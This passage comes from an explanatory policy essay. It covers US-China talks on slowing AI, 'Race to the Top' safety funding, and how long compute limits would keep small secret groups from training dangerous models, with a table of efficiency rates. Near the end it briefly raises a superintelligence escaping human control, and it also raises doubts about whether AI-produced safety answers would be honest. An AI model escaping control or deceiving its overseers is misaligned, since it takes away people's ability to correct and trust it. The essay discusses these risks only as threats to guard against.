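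Some researchers want to use the talks to prepare for a stronger agreement. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to discuss slowing AI. IFP recommends that they jointly develop guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. That work would be useful even if neither government wants a slowdown today, because they would have little time to design an inspection system if a disaster changed their minds.

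### Paying for safety instead

A government could avoid these negotiations by funding safer AI research instead of restricting AI, as McGinnis proposed. It wouldn't give up any advantage or need to find secret projects. But its rivals and any secret groups could ignore the results.

Amodei calls a commercial version of this idea the "Race to the Top". A company adopts a safety practice and attracts talented staff because of it, which pushes its competitors to copy the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, a drawback that McGinnis's grants shared.

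Scher and colleagues are sceptical of some people's hope that AI itself will do the safety research, making a short pause enough. An early system might not be capable enough to solve the problem, while a more capable one might be dangerous before it did. People would also need a way to tell whether the system's answers were honest.

Governments can also pay for defences such as better network security and faster vaccine production. These help against any developer, including those nobody has found. Scher and colleagues agree that defences are worth having but expect at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, to make attacks cheap and defence too difficult. Even where defence wins eventually, as it might in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a while.

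### How far behind secret groups have to stay

A government that mainly wants to protect its national lead doesn't have to stop every small group from doing AI research. If it wants to prevent a catastrophe, it has to ask when a small group could build something dangerous and whether other people would be ready for it.

Suppose that a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, and that a group has 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. The group can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so it needs methods about 500 times as efficient. If the compute required falls by a factor of r every year, the wait is ln 500 / ln r years:

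| Yearly fall in compute | Years until 16 H100s are enough for a one-year run |
|---|---|
| 10x | 2.7 |
| 3x | 5.7 |
| 1.57x | 13.8 |
| 1.2x | 34 |

The first three rates are estimates of progress so far. The last is an invented rate for a world in which most governments restrict AI research and only scattered groups continue. For a halt to last 20 years, the compute required could fall by a factor of at most about 1.36 a year. Limits on chips alone would therefore keep small groups behind for only a few years, and a halt lasting decades would also need very effective restrictions on research.

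The figure of 10²⁶ FLOP could easily be wrong. At the threefold rate, the group would need another 2.1 years if a dangerous system takes ten times as much compute, and 2.1 fewer years if it takes a tenth as much.

Whether a delay is enough depends on the danger. Software companies could use a few years to fix the flaws that a small group's model might exploit, and they would have far more chips than the group. A delay helps less against an engineered virus if nobody can make and distribute a vaccine quickly enough. A single group could cause a disaster by building one superintelligence that escapes human control, so others would have to stop the group or learn to control such a system before the group finished.

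A country that restricts research alone can do little to lengthen the delay, because a secret group could keep using methods published abroad.
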